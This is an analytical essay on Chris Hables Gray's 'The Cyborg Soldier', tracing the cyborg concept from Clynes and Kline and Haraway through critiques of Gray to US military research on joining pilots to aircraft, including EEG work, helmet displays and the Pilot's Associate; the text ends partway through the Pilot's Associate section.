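# Chris Hables Gray's "The Cyborg Soldier": Joining Soldiers to Machines in the US Military

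## Who wrote "The Cyborg Soldier", and what prompted it?

Chris Hables Gray, a scholar of war and technology, published the essay "The Cyborg Soldier: The US Military and the Post-modern Warrior" in 1989, while he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Gray argued that the US military had come to treat soldier and machine as one weapon system and was remaking the soldier to fit it. The essay's central term, "cyborg", was then less than thirty years old.

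### The word "cyborg"

"Cyborg" is short for "cybernetic organism". Cybernetics is the study of control by feedback, in which a system measures its own state and corrects it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Manfred Clynes, who designed physiological instruments at Rockland State Hospital in New York, coined the word in 1960. That September, he and the psychiatrist Nathan Kline, the hospital's director of research, used it in a magazine article, *Cyborgs and space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960). They proposed altering the astronaut's body to suit space instead of enclosing the astronaut in a capsule with an Earth-like environment. They compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that tries to live on land by carrying a little water along.

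Clynes and Kline defined a cyborg as an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". This means that devices are added to a living body, and body and devices together keep the body's internal conditions steady without the wearer having to think about it. In one of their examples, a sensor would measure blood pressure, a controller would compare it with a target chosen for conditions in space, and the difference would set the dose of a drug that raised or lowered it. This system was still a proposal. They could show only a photograph of a 220-gram rat with a pump under its skin that released chemicals at a slow, controlled rate. The rat appears in the caption as "one of the first Cyborgs", but the pump took no measurements and made no corrections, so the word was used more loosely than its definition from the start.

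Clynes and Kline wanted to free astronauts from constantly adjusting equipment to stay alive. An astronaut who had to do this would be "a slave to the machine", they wrote, while automatic regulation would leave him "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". But one of their proposals fits poorly with that aim. Because an astronaut who became psychotic on a long voyage might deny being ill and refuse medication, they suggested that a crewmate or controllers on Earth should be able to trigger an implanted drug pump remotely. The hardware that freed the wearer from routine adjustments could also let someone else control him, which is a more pressing concern in an army than on a voyage of exploration.

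The military was involved from the start, but only as the sponsor of a symposium. Clynes and Kline based their 1960 article on a paper for that symposium, held in San Antonio in May 1960, and they named the sponsor as the Air Force School of Aviation Medicine. Gray later credited NASA, but the 1960 article is the better authority, and Air Force sponsorship also fits his argument better. In *There Will Be War!*, an article on military science fiction, Gray (1994) wrote that "the very possibility of cyborgs is predicated on militarized high technology". The sponsorship of one symposium is weak support for such a broad claim, since Clynes and Kline were writing about astronauts and did not discuss combat.

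### Haraway's manifesto

Donna Haraway, who taught in the History of Consciousness programme at Santa Cruz, made the word political. She addressed her "Manifesto for Cyborgs", published in the *Socialist Review* in 1985, to socialists and feminists, many of whom, she thought, saw only domination in high technology and set an imagined natural body against it. The 2016 reprint, *A Cyborg Manifesto*, describes the cyborg as a hybrid of machine and organism and "a creature of social reality as well as a creature of fiction". Clynes and Kline had a particular device for a particular traveller in mind, but Haraway applied the word to nearly everyone, because medicine, industry and war had by then mixed people with machines so thoroughly that the old boundary between them no longer held.

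On the second page, Haraway called modern war "a cyborg orgy" and said that its code was C3I, the Pentagon's abbreviation for command, control, communication and intelligence, an $84 billion item in the US defence budget for 1984. She described cyborgs as "the illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism", but added that illegitimate offspring are often unfaithful to their origins, meaning that people outside the military could put the cyborg to other uses. She offered two views of a cyborg world. In one, a grid of control closes over the planet and ends in a war waged in the name of defence. In the other, people lose their fear of kinship with animals and machines. She wanted readers to keep both views in mind at once, and gave the Livermore Action Group as an example of the hopeful one. The group was a coalition of engineers, witches, Christians, Leninists and others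 who campaigned to convert a Californian weapons laboratory to peaceful work.

### The 1980s

The war "in the name of defence" referred to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", the space-based shield against nuclear missiles that President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1983. The historian of computing Paul Edwards (1995), in *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace*, describes the years around it as the height of a second Cold War. Military spending rose steeply, and anxiety about nuclear war was higher than at any time since the late 1950s. The public also learned of a long, secret history of computer failures in the American early-warning system, and grew more afraid that a computer error would start a nuclear war. The shield would have depended on the most advanced computers and software ever built. In the autumn of 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, announced the Strategic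 Computing Program to develop machine intelligence for military use. The following year a group of computer specialists founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility to oppose parts of both projects.

The armed forces were also imagining wars they could not yet fight. In a 1994 article, Gray describes a 1985 conference at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, where science-fiction writers joined Air Force researchers, pilots and professional futurists to plan for future war. One of the writers, Susan Shwartz, told Gray about an experiment in which researchers had put a computer chip into a dog's brain, as a step towards doing the same to human pilots. She recalled that an F-15 pilot at the meeting "had a fit on the subject", yet it was Shwartz whom others called squeamish. Gray's source is a letter Shwartz wrote in May 1989, and he names no laboratory or report. The letter is weak evidence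 that the experiment took place, but somewhat better evidence of what people at such a meeting were prepared to discuss.

### How Gray came to the subject

In *Homo Ciborg*, a 2011 essay with the English title "Homo Cyborg: Fifty Years After", Gray recalled that he applied to the History of Consciousness programme at Santa Cruz because of Haraway's manifesto and studied there under her. At first he thought cyborgs were real but placed them mostly in the future and considered them marginal to the present, so he worked on military technology, above all artificial intelligence, and its social consequences. Through that work he soon concluded that the cyborg, usually called a man-machine system or simply a weapon, was the key to the kind of war he was studying. He also took from Haraway the idea that people should accept responsibility for technology rather than merely love or hate it.

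Gray was recalling this more than twenty years later, and people tend to simplify the history of their own ideas, but the titles of his early work fit his account. His dissertation, completed in 1991, two years after the essay, was called "Computers as Weapons and Metaphors: The US Military 1940–1990 and Postmodern War". He seems to have come to the cyborg through his work on computers.

By 2011 Gray was defining a cyborg as any self-regulating system that combines living parts with machine parts. The definition doesn't require an implant. Gray counted people whose immune systems a vaccine has reprogrammed, and Internet users for as long as they are online. By this definition, a pilot is part of a cyborg only while in the cockpit. But if a vaccination is enough, armies have had cyborg soldiers for as long as they have vaccinated recruits, so Gray needed the weapon as well as the definition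 to explain what was new in the 1980s.

### The man-machine weapon system

The military uses the term "man-machine weapon system" for a weapon and its human operator designed as one unit. For example, when a fighter pilot with a helmet display turns to look at an enemy aircraft, cockpit sensors track the helmet's position, and a computer works out the pilot's line of sight and points the missile's seeker along it. A symbol appears on the visor when the seeker has found the target. The pilot then fires, or looks somewhere else and the cycle begins again. Information passes back and forth between pilot and machine several times in a few seconds. Engineers have to allow for the pilot's neck, eyes and reaction time as well as the missile's range.

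A human need not be in charge of the loop. Edwards describes Igloo White, a US Air Force operation from 1967 to 1972 against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the North Vietnamese supply route through Laos. Aircrews scattered thousands of sensors, disguised as twigs, plants and animal droppings, to detect engine noise, body heat and even the smell of urine. A signal appeared as a moving white "worm" on a screen at a command centre in Thailand. Computers worked out its speed and direction, the centre radioed coordinates to jets on patrol, and the jets' own navigation computers steered them to the right square of the map. The central computers could also release the bombs, and the pilot might do nothing but watch the jungle below catch fire. The whole sequence normally took no more than five minutes.

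It also worked much less well than the Air Force said. Officials claimed more than 35,000 trucks destroyed, at a cost of nearly $1 billion a year, but according to a 1971 Senate report, the previous year's figure was far higher than the number of trucks the US embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The guerrillas set out decoys to fool the sensors, and in 1972 the communist side still launched a major offensive in the South with tanks and artillery. Anyone who relies on military descriptions of such systems, as Gray often did, has to allow for the possibility that the systems worked less well than described.

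Gray treated "man-machine weapon system" and "cyborg soldier" as two names for one thing. In the 1994 article he listed, among the ideas then current in the US military, the "necessity for cybernetically connected man-machine weapon systems—cyborg soldiers". The words "cyborg soldiers" look like his own gloss, since institutions that built such systems tended to avoid the word "cyborg". Gray observed in 2011 that NASA had never accepted it and preferred technical terms such as "human-machine systems". His gloss is still fair, because Clynes and Kline introduced the word "cyborg" while asking how to create "self-regulating man-machine systems". But when Gray writes about the military's cyborgs, he is usually applying his own concept to the military's hardware.

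### Postmodern war

Gray also uses the term "postmodern war", by which he means war since the Second World War. His most compact account of it is in a note to the 1994 article, published five years after the essay. He took the phrase from the literary critic Fredric Jameson, who had called Vietnam the first postmodern war. Gray noted that military historians generally date "modern war" from the 1500s to the middle of the twentieth century. Modern war tended towards total war, in which a state uses everything it has against the enemy, but nuclear weapons made that suicidal. States have since fought limited wars while staying permanently mobilised, and the richer ones have relied increasingly on computers and other high technology. Gray's term also covers low-technology guerrilla war, which can beat a computerised army under the right conditions.

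Gray chose the label "postmodern" over at least a dozen rivals he knew of, among them "technowar", "permanent war" and "cyberwar", for two reasons. First, he thought the break with total war was deep enough to need a name that comes after "modern". Second, he saw enough resemblance between the new kind of war and what critics were calling postmodern in art, literature and economics to persuade him that something systematic was going on. The first reason is much stronger because it rests on a change that anyone can date and check. The resemblance is a matter of impression, and Gray himself conceded that writers applied "postmodern" very unevenly across fields.

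Human-machine weapons are relevant here because a state that cannot use all its force has good reason to seek an advantage in the quality of its machines and information. In *Posthuman Soldiers in Postmodern War*, Gray (2003) called such weapons a key aspect of postmodern war and dated their spread from 1939.

### Cyborg Worlds

The essay first appeared as a chapter of *Cyborg Worlds*, a 186-page book edited by Les Levidow and Kevin Robins (1989) and published by Free Association Books in London and Columbia University Press in New York. The book contains an introduction and seven essays on military technology, automated war and the relation between people and machines in factories and the army. Levidow was managing editor of *Science as Culture* and had held the same post at its predecessor, the *Radical Science Journal*.

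Levidow and Robins subtitled the book *The Military Information Society* because they held that the information society had military roots. Writers of the time used "information society" for an economy in which handling information replaces heavy industry, and they tended to describe its arrival as peaceful. Robins made the case again with Frank Webster in *Times of the Technoculture*, on the P2P Foundation's site. They wrote that the military principle of "command and control" is at the cutting edge of developments in information technology, and that enthusiasts for a "post-industrial" age of peace and plenty overlook this. Edwards also found that military priorities did much to set the general direction of American computer research after the Second World War, though his agreement is not wholly independent, since he cites Gray's dissertation.

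Gray's chapter runs from page 43 to page 73 and is about the soldier. In 1994, he cited it for the range of things the military was investigating for possible use in war, from death rays and force fields to Zen and extrasensory perception.

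## What does Gray say is being done to the soldier?

In Gray's account, weapons had become too fast and demanding for an unaided person to manage, so the US military began redesigning the person as a component. It changed soldiers' minds, habits and bodies. Simulators and remote weapons distanced soldiers from the results of killing, and the new soldier had to meet an ideal of emotionless reason.

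Gray reworked this argument for more than twenty years, so it matters which version a phrase comes from. Honey's 2015 doctoral thesis on cyborgs in fiction, feminism and war, *Change for the machines*, quotes several passages of the 1989 essay. Gray published a more systematic version in 1997 as a chapter of *Postmodern War* called "The Cyborg Soldier: Future/Present".

### Fitting the person to the weapon

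Gray's 1989 argument starts from a policy that he says the Pentagon had followed since the Second World War. This "Strategy of High Technology", as he calls it in a passage that Honey quotes, treats technical innovation as what shapes strategy and wins wars. An army that believes this can't turn down a new weapon just because its soldiers are too slow, too tired or too frightened to use it well, so it has to deal with those limits in the soldiers.

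One option is to remove the human from the weapon system. In his 1994 article on science fiction, Gray describes US Navy reports from 1945 on defending ships against Japanese suicide aircraft. The analysts wanted anti-aircraft guns with "fully automatic features" and a "quick solution time", which reminded Gray of the Phalanx, a later automatic gun for warships. The other option, which produces Gray's cyborg, is to keep the human and improve the fit with the machine.

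In 1989 Gray drew the language of fitting from the Human Resources Research Office (HumRRO), which had worked on the US military's problems since 1951. HumRRO used the terms "human engineering", "human quality control" and the "man/weapon system". Quality control is a factory term for checking parts against a specification, so applying it to recruits implies that there is a specification for them too. By 1997 Gray was putting the point more strongly. He wrote that the soldier was now "(re)constructed and (re)programmed to fit integrally into the weapon systems", no longer merely influenced by weapons. Cristina Masters, who writes on gender and war, quotes this and other passages of the book in Eurozine's *Cyborg soldiers and militarised masculinities* (2010).

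HumRRO's vocabulary is good evidence that the military thought of soldier and weapon as one unit, but weaker evidence about which had to adapt to the other. "Human engineering" ordinarily means designing equipment around what people can do, which is nearly the reverse of what Gray feared. A helmet sight that follows the pilot's gaze, for example, is a machine adapted to the pilot's body. To show that soldiers were being adapted too, Gray needed evidence of changes to them.

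### Mind, habits and body

In 1997 Gray sorted the changes to soldiers under three headings borrowed from computing, each covering a part of the human being. "Wetware" is the mind and hormones, "software" is habits, skills and discipline, and "hardware" is the physical body.

The software is the oldest part. Masters cites the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described a way of training bodies to move with whatever technique and speed an authority chose, and traced it to the eighteenth century. Drill sergeants trained soldiers this way in barracks long before computers existed. The wetware is newer. The 1989 essay reported that the United States had been testing drugs on soldiers since the 1950s, and Honey connects this work with what HumRRO called "psychotechnology". Most of the hardware was still to come.

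In 1989, Gray put all of these changes together in a passage that asks readers to imagine themselves as the soldier and ends with "You are a cyborg soldier". The soldier's immune system has been programmed against venereal disease, viruses, bacteria and toxins. Drugs or psychological programming protect the soldier's mind from stress, fear, heat, cold and fatigue. The soldier has bionic parts, eye inserts and a brain wired to a "mechanical associate". Computers monitor the soldier, who also monitors them. The soldier controls enormous destructive power and rides in a compartment sealed against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, guarded by weapons that include autonomous ones.

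No soldier in 1989 was in this condition. Gray combined things at very different stages: vaccination was routine, drug testing was decades old, and the wired brain was something researchers hoped to achieve. The passage can be read as a picture of where several lines of research would lead if they all succeeded and were applied to the same soldier, but it would be badly misleading as a description of the army at the time. The phrase "Future/Present" in the title of the 1997 chapter allows both readings, although Gray placed the chapter in the part of the book called "The Future".

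The imagined soldier is also an odd mixture of power and subjection, commanding vast resources while computers monitor him and drugs regulate his fear. This is hard to reconcile with Gray's 2011 claim that any non-trivial cyborg is "out of control", meaning that it regulates itself and nobody can control it from outside. By that standard the soldier isn't a cyborg on his own. The self-regulating system would have to include the computers, and probably the officers, monitoring him.

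### Distance and "pure intelligence"

Redesigning the soldier also changes what the soldier experiences. In 1997 Gray wrote of "a kind of isolation" from the violence of war that lets people fight without restraint because they are "removed from the bloody results of their decisions". He thought technology was becoming a shield for humans and might eventually take over their responsibility as well.

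Masters applies the point about isolation to simulated training. At an American training centre in Hohenfels, Germany, soldiers fight mock battles with lasers, and a man who is hit reads from a card how badly he is hurt. An American colonel insisted that, apart from that, there was "nothing simulated" about the place. Masters also quotes a fighter pilot from NATO's campaign over Kosovo, who said that a pilot sees things such as a building, a truck or a bridge, not eyes. The pilot said he had no Serbian in mind because he "was shooting at a radar pulse".

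The pilot's remark is direct evidence that at least one man felt the separation Gray described, and he attributed it to fighting from the air. The case against simulation is weaker. The colonel was boasting of realism, and training that feels like war might equally prepare soldiers for the harm war does. Masters herself mentions the growing number of soldiers with post-traumatic stress disorder, so whatever isolation the technology gave them wasn't enough to prevent it.

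Gray believed that an ideal of "pure intelligence" lay behind all this. In a 1997 book, he placed that ideal at the heart of the dream of absolute information and described it as "masculine, mathematical, emotionless and instrumentalist" reason. Instrumentalist reasoning means working out how to reach a goal without considering whether the goal is good. The book also described artificial intelligence researchers in the US military who wanted intelligence with no body, and who hoped eventually to copy a particular person's consciousness into an artificial brain. Anyone who starts from that ideal will see fear, fatigue and guilt as faults to be engineered away, and may come to see the drugs taken by the soldier Gray described in 1989 as repairs.

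"Masculine" is the most disputable word in the description. An army can want its soldiers to stay calm without thinking of calm as manly. Gray's 1994 article offers some support for the word, though the evidence comes from novels. It draws on James William Gibson's study of techno-thrillers, the near-future war stories that Tom Clancy made popular. Gibson called them romances for men. Their heroes are educated professionals who fight with their minds and advanced machines instead of their muscles, but their victories are as much male victories as Rambo's.

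### The soldier in science fiction

Gray's larger claim in the 1994 article is that military planners and writers of pro-war science fiction had come to share the same ideas. Both groups believed that information was the most important "force multiplier", the military's term for anything that makes a given force more effective, and that new technology gave the decisive edge in battle. They also wanted soldiers joined to their weapons. According to Gray, Robert Heinlein set out the basic features of the cyborg infantryman in his 1959 novel *Starship Troopers*, and neither the military's ideal nor the fiction had changed much since.

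Gray's best evidence is about people who worked in both military technology and science fiction. Jerry Pournelle began as an aviation psychologist and systems engineer at Boeing and was general editor of a top-secret study of strategic doctrine and missile technology. In 1970 he published *The Strategy of Technology* with Stefan Possony and Francis Kane, which urged the United States to develop high-technology weapons. He later edited *War World*, a fiction series in which a race of warriors breeds cyborgs who "exist only to fight". The idea of joining people to machines could have come from his work rather than from fiction, since aviation psychologists study how people and aircraft work together.

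The evidence about Heinlein is weaker. Heinlein recalled recruiting a group of fellow writers during the Second World War to study defences against suicide aircraft at a naval laboratory in Philadelphia. L. Sprague de Camp, whom Heinlein named as one of them, told Gray that he had not worked on any such report and had spent the time testing aircraft parts in a cold room. Gray checked naval records, found that they fitted the general outline of Heinlein's story, and accepted it except for de Camp's involvement. That judgment is reasonable, but it depends heavily on Heinlein's memory four decades later.

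Politicians sometimes drew on fiction too. As a candidate for vice-president in 1988, Dan Quayle cited Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* in support of missiles that fighter jets could fire at satellites. Gray denied that science fiction alone causes anyone to build weapons, and called contemporary war "obscenely over-determined", meaning that it has far more causes than it needs. His material shows that fiction and the military shared a vocabulary and that several people worked in both, but it contains no case in which a novelist changed what the military did to a soldier's body.

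Not all the writers liked what they imagined. Susan Shwartz, the novelist who was troubled by talk of a chip in a dog's brain, wrote a story about cloned cyborgs linked by computers into fighting teams. She told Gray she wanted to ask when following orders means committing unlawful acts. That question is hard to put to the soldier of 1989, whose fear and stress someone else has already switched off.

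### From one soldier to several types

In 1989 Gray described a single cyborg soldier and asked the reader to imagine being him. By 2003 he was writing that better interfaces between people and machines had already produced "several types of actual cyborg soldiers". He named pilot-cyborgs; tele-operators, who run machines from a distance; info-cyborgs, who range from political operatives to clerks and include everyone who serves the computers and weapon systems; and various fighting cyborg soldiers and sailors.

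The types differ by job and by the machine used in it, and none requires a drug or an implant. This makes Gray's 2003 claim much easier to confirm than his 1989 vision, but also much more modest. A clerk at a military computer terminal, for example, has undergone nothing like what Gray had earlier asked his readers to imagine.

Gray contrasted these types with the irregular fighter, whom many commentators described as "bestial". He thought it no coincidence that so-called "prehuman" kinds of war had broken out just as humanity was close to producing posthumans, people so altered that they would no longer count as human in the ordinary sense. He connected the two through a crisis in war, arguing that technology had made modern war impossible and posthumans probable. It is hard to see what evidence could count for or against this connection. By 2011 Gray no longer kept to the contrast and treated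 irregular fighters as cyborgs too, describing al-Qaeda, with its "cyborg suicide systems", decentralised command and links to the media, as a reflection of the high-tech forces of the United States and NATO.

### If everyone is a cyborg

As Gray uses it, "cyborg" covers the fighter pilot, the filing clerk and the suicide bomber, so it may not tell us much about any of them. It also covers vaccinated people and Internet users, which makes nearly every soldier and civilian a cyborg.

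Gray knew that the word "cyborg" was broad. In *Cyborg Citizen* (2001), which Honey quotes, he called it "as useless a term as tool or machine", though also as powerful. He argued that its breadth does no harm if people go on to ask which cyborgs a society will have and which it will exclude or never create, which he considered the real issue. Ten years later he told readers to stop worrying about whether they were cyborgs and to ask what kind they were.

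This reply is good but limited. "Machine" is a useful word even though it covers both sewing machines and tanks, but calling a tank a machine explains little about it. The detail has to come from answering the second question, and Gray drew some distinctions that help. In *The Cyborg Handbook* (1995), as Honey reports, he distinguished technology that restores a lost organ or limb, technology that makes a person indistinguishable from the normal, technology that reconfigures the body for an unfamiliar environment, and technology that enhances it. He added that some changes degrade a person into something less than human. By these distinctions, a pacemaker restores, while a drug that keeps a healthy soldier alert without sleep enhances, and would also degrade him if it dulled his judgment.

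In 2011 Gray added the question of who decides on a modification. He didn't apply it to soldiers in particular, but it suits them well. Soldiers under orders have much less freedom to refuse a device or a drug than civilians, who usually can, and the people who choose the modification have the war in mind as well as the patient. On this account, consent and purpose set the soldier apart, a conclusion that the term "cyborg" suggests but doesn't establish.

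Honey's narrower complaint is that even the best-equipped American soldiers of the 1991 Gulf War were "temporary cyborgs". They took off their armour and goggles after patrol, and their service drugs would wear off, whereas the cyborgs of science fiction can't change back. Gray's definition allows for temporary cyborgs, but the complaint does apply to his soldier of 1989, whose bionic parts sound meant to be permanent. It has less force against what Gray called software, because the habits of military training remain after the equipment is gone, and Honey allows that trauma and other lasting damage may remain too.

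### Has the machine taken over?

Honey thinks Gray's soldier has changed too little to be called a cyborg, while Masters thinks Gray still leaves the soldier too much at the centre. Gray uses hardware, software and wetware for three layers of a person that the military works on. Masters uses hardware to mean high-technology weapons, software to mean information and communication technology, and wetware to mean the whole human soldier. In her account, the soldier is now the weakest part of the system, and the military would like to reduce that part.

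Masters argues that discipline has reached its limit. Foucault's drill sergeants could keep improving their men, but in her reading the twenty-first-century US military believes that human beings can't be improved much further. They tire, they break down, and the public objects when they die in battle. So the military has moved the qualities it used to look for in men, such as strength, reason and self-control, onto machines. The machine becomes the subject of war, the one that acts. A soldier without it becomes someone who needs protection, and in that sense, she argues, the military has "feminised" him. Haraway had hoped that the cyborg would prove unfaithful to its military origins, but Masters thinks it has been rather faithful to them.

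Some of Honey's evidence supports this. She cites Richard Godfrey, Simon Lilley and Joanna Brewis's study of *Jarhead*, the film about Marine snipers in the Gulf War. The snipers discover that they matter less to the military than the jets overhead, and their own side's technology begins to look like the enemy.

The best reply on Gray's behalf is that the weakest part of a system isn't the least important one. Engineers give most attention to whatever limits the system, and an army that had given up on human beings would have no reason to spend money on keeping them awake and unafraid. Masters concedes that computers "do not function without the presence of humans". She also quotes a US colonel's remark that "it is the software engineer who kills now". The engineer is away from the battlefield but is still a human being, which fits Gray's info-cyborgs better than it fits a machine that acts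 on its own.

Soldiers have also continued to speak for themselves. Honey discusses Colby Buzzell and Jason Hartley, who started blogs while serving in Iraq and, like other soldiers who wrote memoirs of that war, came home disillusioned. She thinks they partly resemble the unfaithful offspring Haraway had hoped for, though she grants that their boredom could also support Masters. The memoirs can't settle the matter, because Masters is writing about how the military represents its soldiers, and soldiers may hold views that military doctrine leaves out. But they do show that the change Masters describes hadn't reached the soldiers' own view of who was fighting the war.

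### What reviewers made of the 1997 book

Other critics were less concerned with Gray's theory than with whether his details were reliable and his writing understandable. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Postmodern War* (1997) thought its style would shut out almost anyone without a good command of "cyber-age and deconstructionist vocabularies". The same reviewer found Gray most effective on how planning and management developed in the US military after 1945. His argument about the soldier rests on that history, which also provides his plainest material, such as HumRRO's talk of quality control.

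Clay Spinuzzi (2010), in *Reading :: Postmodern War*, was harsher. He said Gray had confused "netwar", John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt's term for conflict between loosely organised networks, with network-centric warfare, a doctrine for linking conventional forces. He thought Gray had misrepresented the sociologist Bruno Latour as wanting human rights for nonhumans. He also objected that Gray had recommended the Bhagavad-Gita to artificial intelligence researchers, forgetting that its hero learns to put his conscience aside and slaughter his enemies "for the glory of Shiva". Spinuzzi was himself mistaken about the god who counsels the hero, who is Krishna. Because of the errors he saw in the book, Spinuzzi was reluctant to take many of its assertions at face value.

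Most of these mistakes have no bearing on the soldier, but one of Spinuzzi's examples does. Gray had quoted the owner of the New England Patriots, an American football team, to show that people think of weapons as male and of the enemy as female. This is poor evidence for a claim about military thinking, and it weakens what was already the weakest part of the argument, the claim that the ideal behind the new soldier is "masculine".

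Even so, Spinuzzi listed Gray's statement that "war is becoming cyborgian" among the book's best contributions, and added "think Predator", the American drone. The drone fits Gray's 2003 account very well, because its pilot is a tele-operator. It fits his 1989 account rather badly, because the pilot sits in a room on the ground, far from the altitude, heat and cold that the drugs and implants were supposed to make bearable.

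## How were pilots to be joined to their aircraft, and did it work?

From the early 1970s, the US military paid for research on reading pilots' brain waves, building displays and weapon aiming into the helmet, and writing software that would advise a pilot as a second crew member would. Only the helmet sight became ordinary equipment. The brain-wave research produced good science but no cockpit device. The advisory software flew in a test helicopter, after work on an earlier version for fighters had stalled.

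### Too much for one person

The problem Gray described was most acute for fighter pilots. *Biotechnology Research Requirements For Aeronautical Systems Through The Year 2000* (Southwest Research Institute, 1982), written for the Air Force by engineers and life scientists, warned that technology "threatens to outstrip man's ability to cope". New engines and materials let an aircraft hold turns so tight that the acceleration exceeded what a body could tolerate. Its electronics could also produce data faster than a crew could absorb it and decide what to do. Brigadier General Ronald Yates, who ran the F-16 fighter programme, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane* (1984) that a pilot was bombarded with compressed information from many sources at once and often "doesn't know what to do first".

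The 1982 study also gives Gray some of the evidence he needed that planners were willing to change people as well as machines. The first of its four remedies for a mission too demanding for its crew was to "modify the individual". The others were to modify the equipment, modify the task, or combine these approaches. The study called for research on drugs to protect pilots from stress. It also suggested that each crew member might carry a card holding a personal performance profile and plug it into the aircraft's computer before take-off, as part of a scheme for detecting when someone's performance was about to fail. These were recommendations for research, though, and much of the rest of the study concerned displays, simulators and protective suits.

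### Reading brain waves

The most literal attempt to join pilot and aircraft had begun about a decade earlier at DARPA, then called ARPA. Weinberger, in *The Bunny, the Witch, and the War Room*, traces it to George Lawrence, an ARPA psychologist. From 1970 Lawrence ran a programme that trained people to control their heart rate and blood pressure by showing them live readings from sensors. Researchers hoped that the pilot of a damaged aircraft could use this skill to stay calm, but Lawrence concluded that the more ambitious uses were probably out of reach, and he turned his attention to the brain.

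Weinberger dates the new programme, Biocybernetics, to 1972, but official papers suggest a slightly later start. Thompson (1974), in *Biocybernetics*, reported to ARPA on work done during 1973, and Judith Daly, in *Close Coupled Man Machine Systems Research*, gives the fiscal year 1974, which began in July 1973. Daly managed the programme and wrote its closing report. She explained that it was meant to correct an imbalance between machine and operator. A machine can easily flood its operator with displays, but the operator can answer only through a few slow channels, most of them already busy. Brain signals would add another channel. The programme was premised on working with "intact humans", so it involved no implants.

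The programme's main instrument was the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records faint voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Other brain activity normally hides the response to a single event, such as a warning light. Researchers can cancel out that activity by averaging many recordings made after the same kind of event, but a pilot in combat can't wait for an average, so the programme put a lot of effort into detecting the response in a single recording. Its most useful signal was the P300, a wave that follows a surprising event relevant to the task. The wave's delay showed how long the person had taken to classify the event, and its size gave an idea of how likely the person had thought the event was.

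Kempster (1976), in *Mind-Reading Machine Tells Secrets of the Brain*, described how this might work in the air. Electrodes in the pilot's radio earphones would send brain signals to a small computer, which would determine what the pilot was paying attention to. The computer would sound an alert if the pilot dived through inattention, but not if the dive was deliberate. Scientists at the University of Illinois expected to test the system in ground trainers within two years and in aircraft within five. Each pilot would first have to calibrate the system by thinking a set series of thoughts, because the same brain signal means different things in different people.

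Researchers at two other laboratories wanted to use brain signals as commands. At the Stanford Research Institute, Lawrence Pinneo worked with a subject who steered a dot by thinking about its movements, according to Time's *Mind-Reading Computer*. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Jacques Vidal's subjects moved an object through a maze on a screen, in Weinberger's words "just by thinking". That phrase probably overstates what the method did, since Daly records that the UCLA group worked mainly on the brain's early responses to what a person sees, and wanted to tell which part of the retina a stimulus had reached. Such a system in effect detects where someone is looking, which an eye tracker can do without electrodes on the scalp. Daly's list of the programme's accomplishments mentions the UCLA work but not Pinneo's.

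Kempster put the cost at $1 million a year. Daly's accounts, apparently in thousands of dollars, total about $2.7 million for fiscal years 1976 to 1979. More than three-quarters went to Illinois, which ran the only project to last all five years. The programme greatly improved understanding of the P300 and produced new ways to measure how hard a person's mind is working. But it never ran a complete loop between person and machine in a realistic setting, which Daly called its major unfulfilled objective. She blamed budget cuts and the high cost of such a trial, and thought more laboratory work would be better value. Other agencies took over the funding at Illinois, while DARPA's interest seems to have faded until 1999, according to Asimov Press' *DARPA Neurotechnology*.

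An early description of the programme predicted that a computer would "soon" be able to detect whether a pilot had seen a warning, understood it and intended to respond. "I made it up," Lawrence later told Weinberger about some of the more fantastical applications.

The idea came up again in 1982, when the Southwest Research Institute study recommended research on controlling aircraft through muscle signals and "the direct tapping of brain signals". Vidal sat on the study group for automation and the information interface, so the recommendation was hardly independent.

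### Helmets, voices and the Super Cockpit

Another member of that group, Thomas Furness, was an Air Force engineer who worked on helmets. The simplest helmet device was the aiming sight, and in 1984 the Air Force was preparing to test one on the AFTI/F-16, an experimental version of the F-16. The aircraft already recognised some spoken commands, and pilots could set up its weapons by voice with reasonable reliability. Firing weapons requires greater reliability, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that pilots might keep switches for dropping bombs and launching missiles, in case the computer registered a command nobody had given. About a decade later, a senior Air Force officer was still pointing out, in an article by Barrie, Moxon and Warwick, that "shoot" sounds much like a four-letter expletive in some American dialects.

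Furness's Super Cockpit programme, which he led at Wright-Patterson in the later 1980s, was much more ambitious. Its helmet was to replace most of the instrument panel. It would track the pilot's head movements and show a computer-generated scene of terrain, targets, threats and flight data, each in its true direction, so that the pilot could fly without seeing outside. The pilot would select things by looking, pointing or speaking. Furness had already built a ground simulator with a very bulky helmet to test parts of the idea, but the full Super Cockpit never reached a combat aircraft.

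Similar schemes were still experimental in the mid-1990s. Barrie and colleagues describe a British project for a helmet display 60 degrees wide, and French paper studies of a cockpit without windows. Replacing the canopy with a closed cockpit would protect the pilot's eyes from enemy lasers and reduce drag. They also call the pilot the aircraft's "most vulnerable subsystem" and recognize that a pilot who sees only through sensors doesn't need to be on board.

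The plain helmet sight did much better. By then Israel, Russia and South Africa had it in service. Several years later, Warwick reported that US forces were still a year from receiving the model chosen as standard for most of their fighters.

### The Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate, one of three showcase applications of the Strategic Computing Program, was meant to take over some of the pilot's thinking without changing the pilot's body. The Good Science Project's history of those applications describes an argument inside DARPA over whether to have them at all. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to fund broad research and thought it foolish to promise particular products. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, didn't believe Congress would pay for a "technology base". Cooper won, and built the pitch around an assistant for Air Force pilots, a battle-management system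 for the Navy and a self-driving vehicle for the Army.

After preliminary studies, development began in 1986. DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed for an air-to-air version and $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft for an air-to-ground one. Each company was willing to cover half the development costs because it hoped to gain an advantage in bidding for the Air Force's next fighter.

The software consisted of five expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. The first assessed the situation around the aircraft, the second monitored the aircraft's equipment, the third planned the mission, and the fourth proposed tactics. The fifth, the pilot-vehicle interface, handled communication with the pilot and had a spoken vocabulary of about fifty commands.

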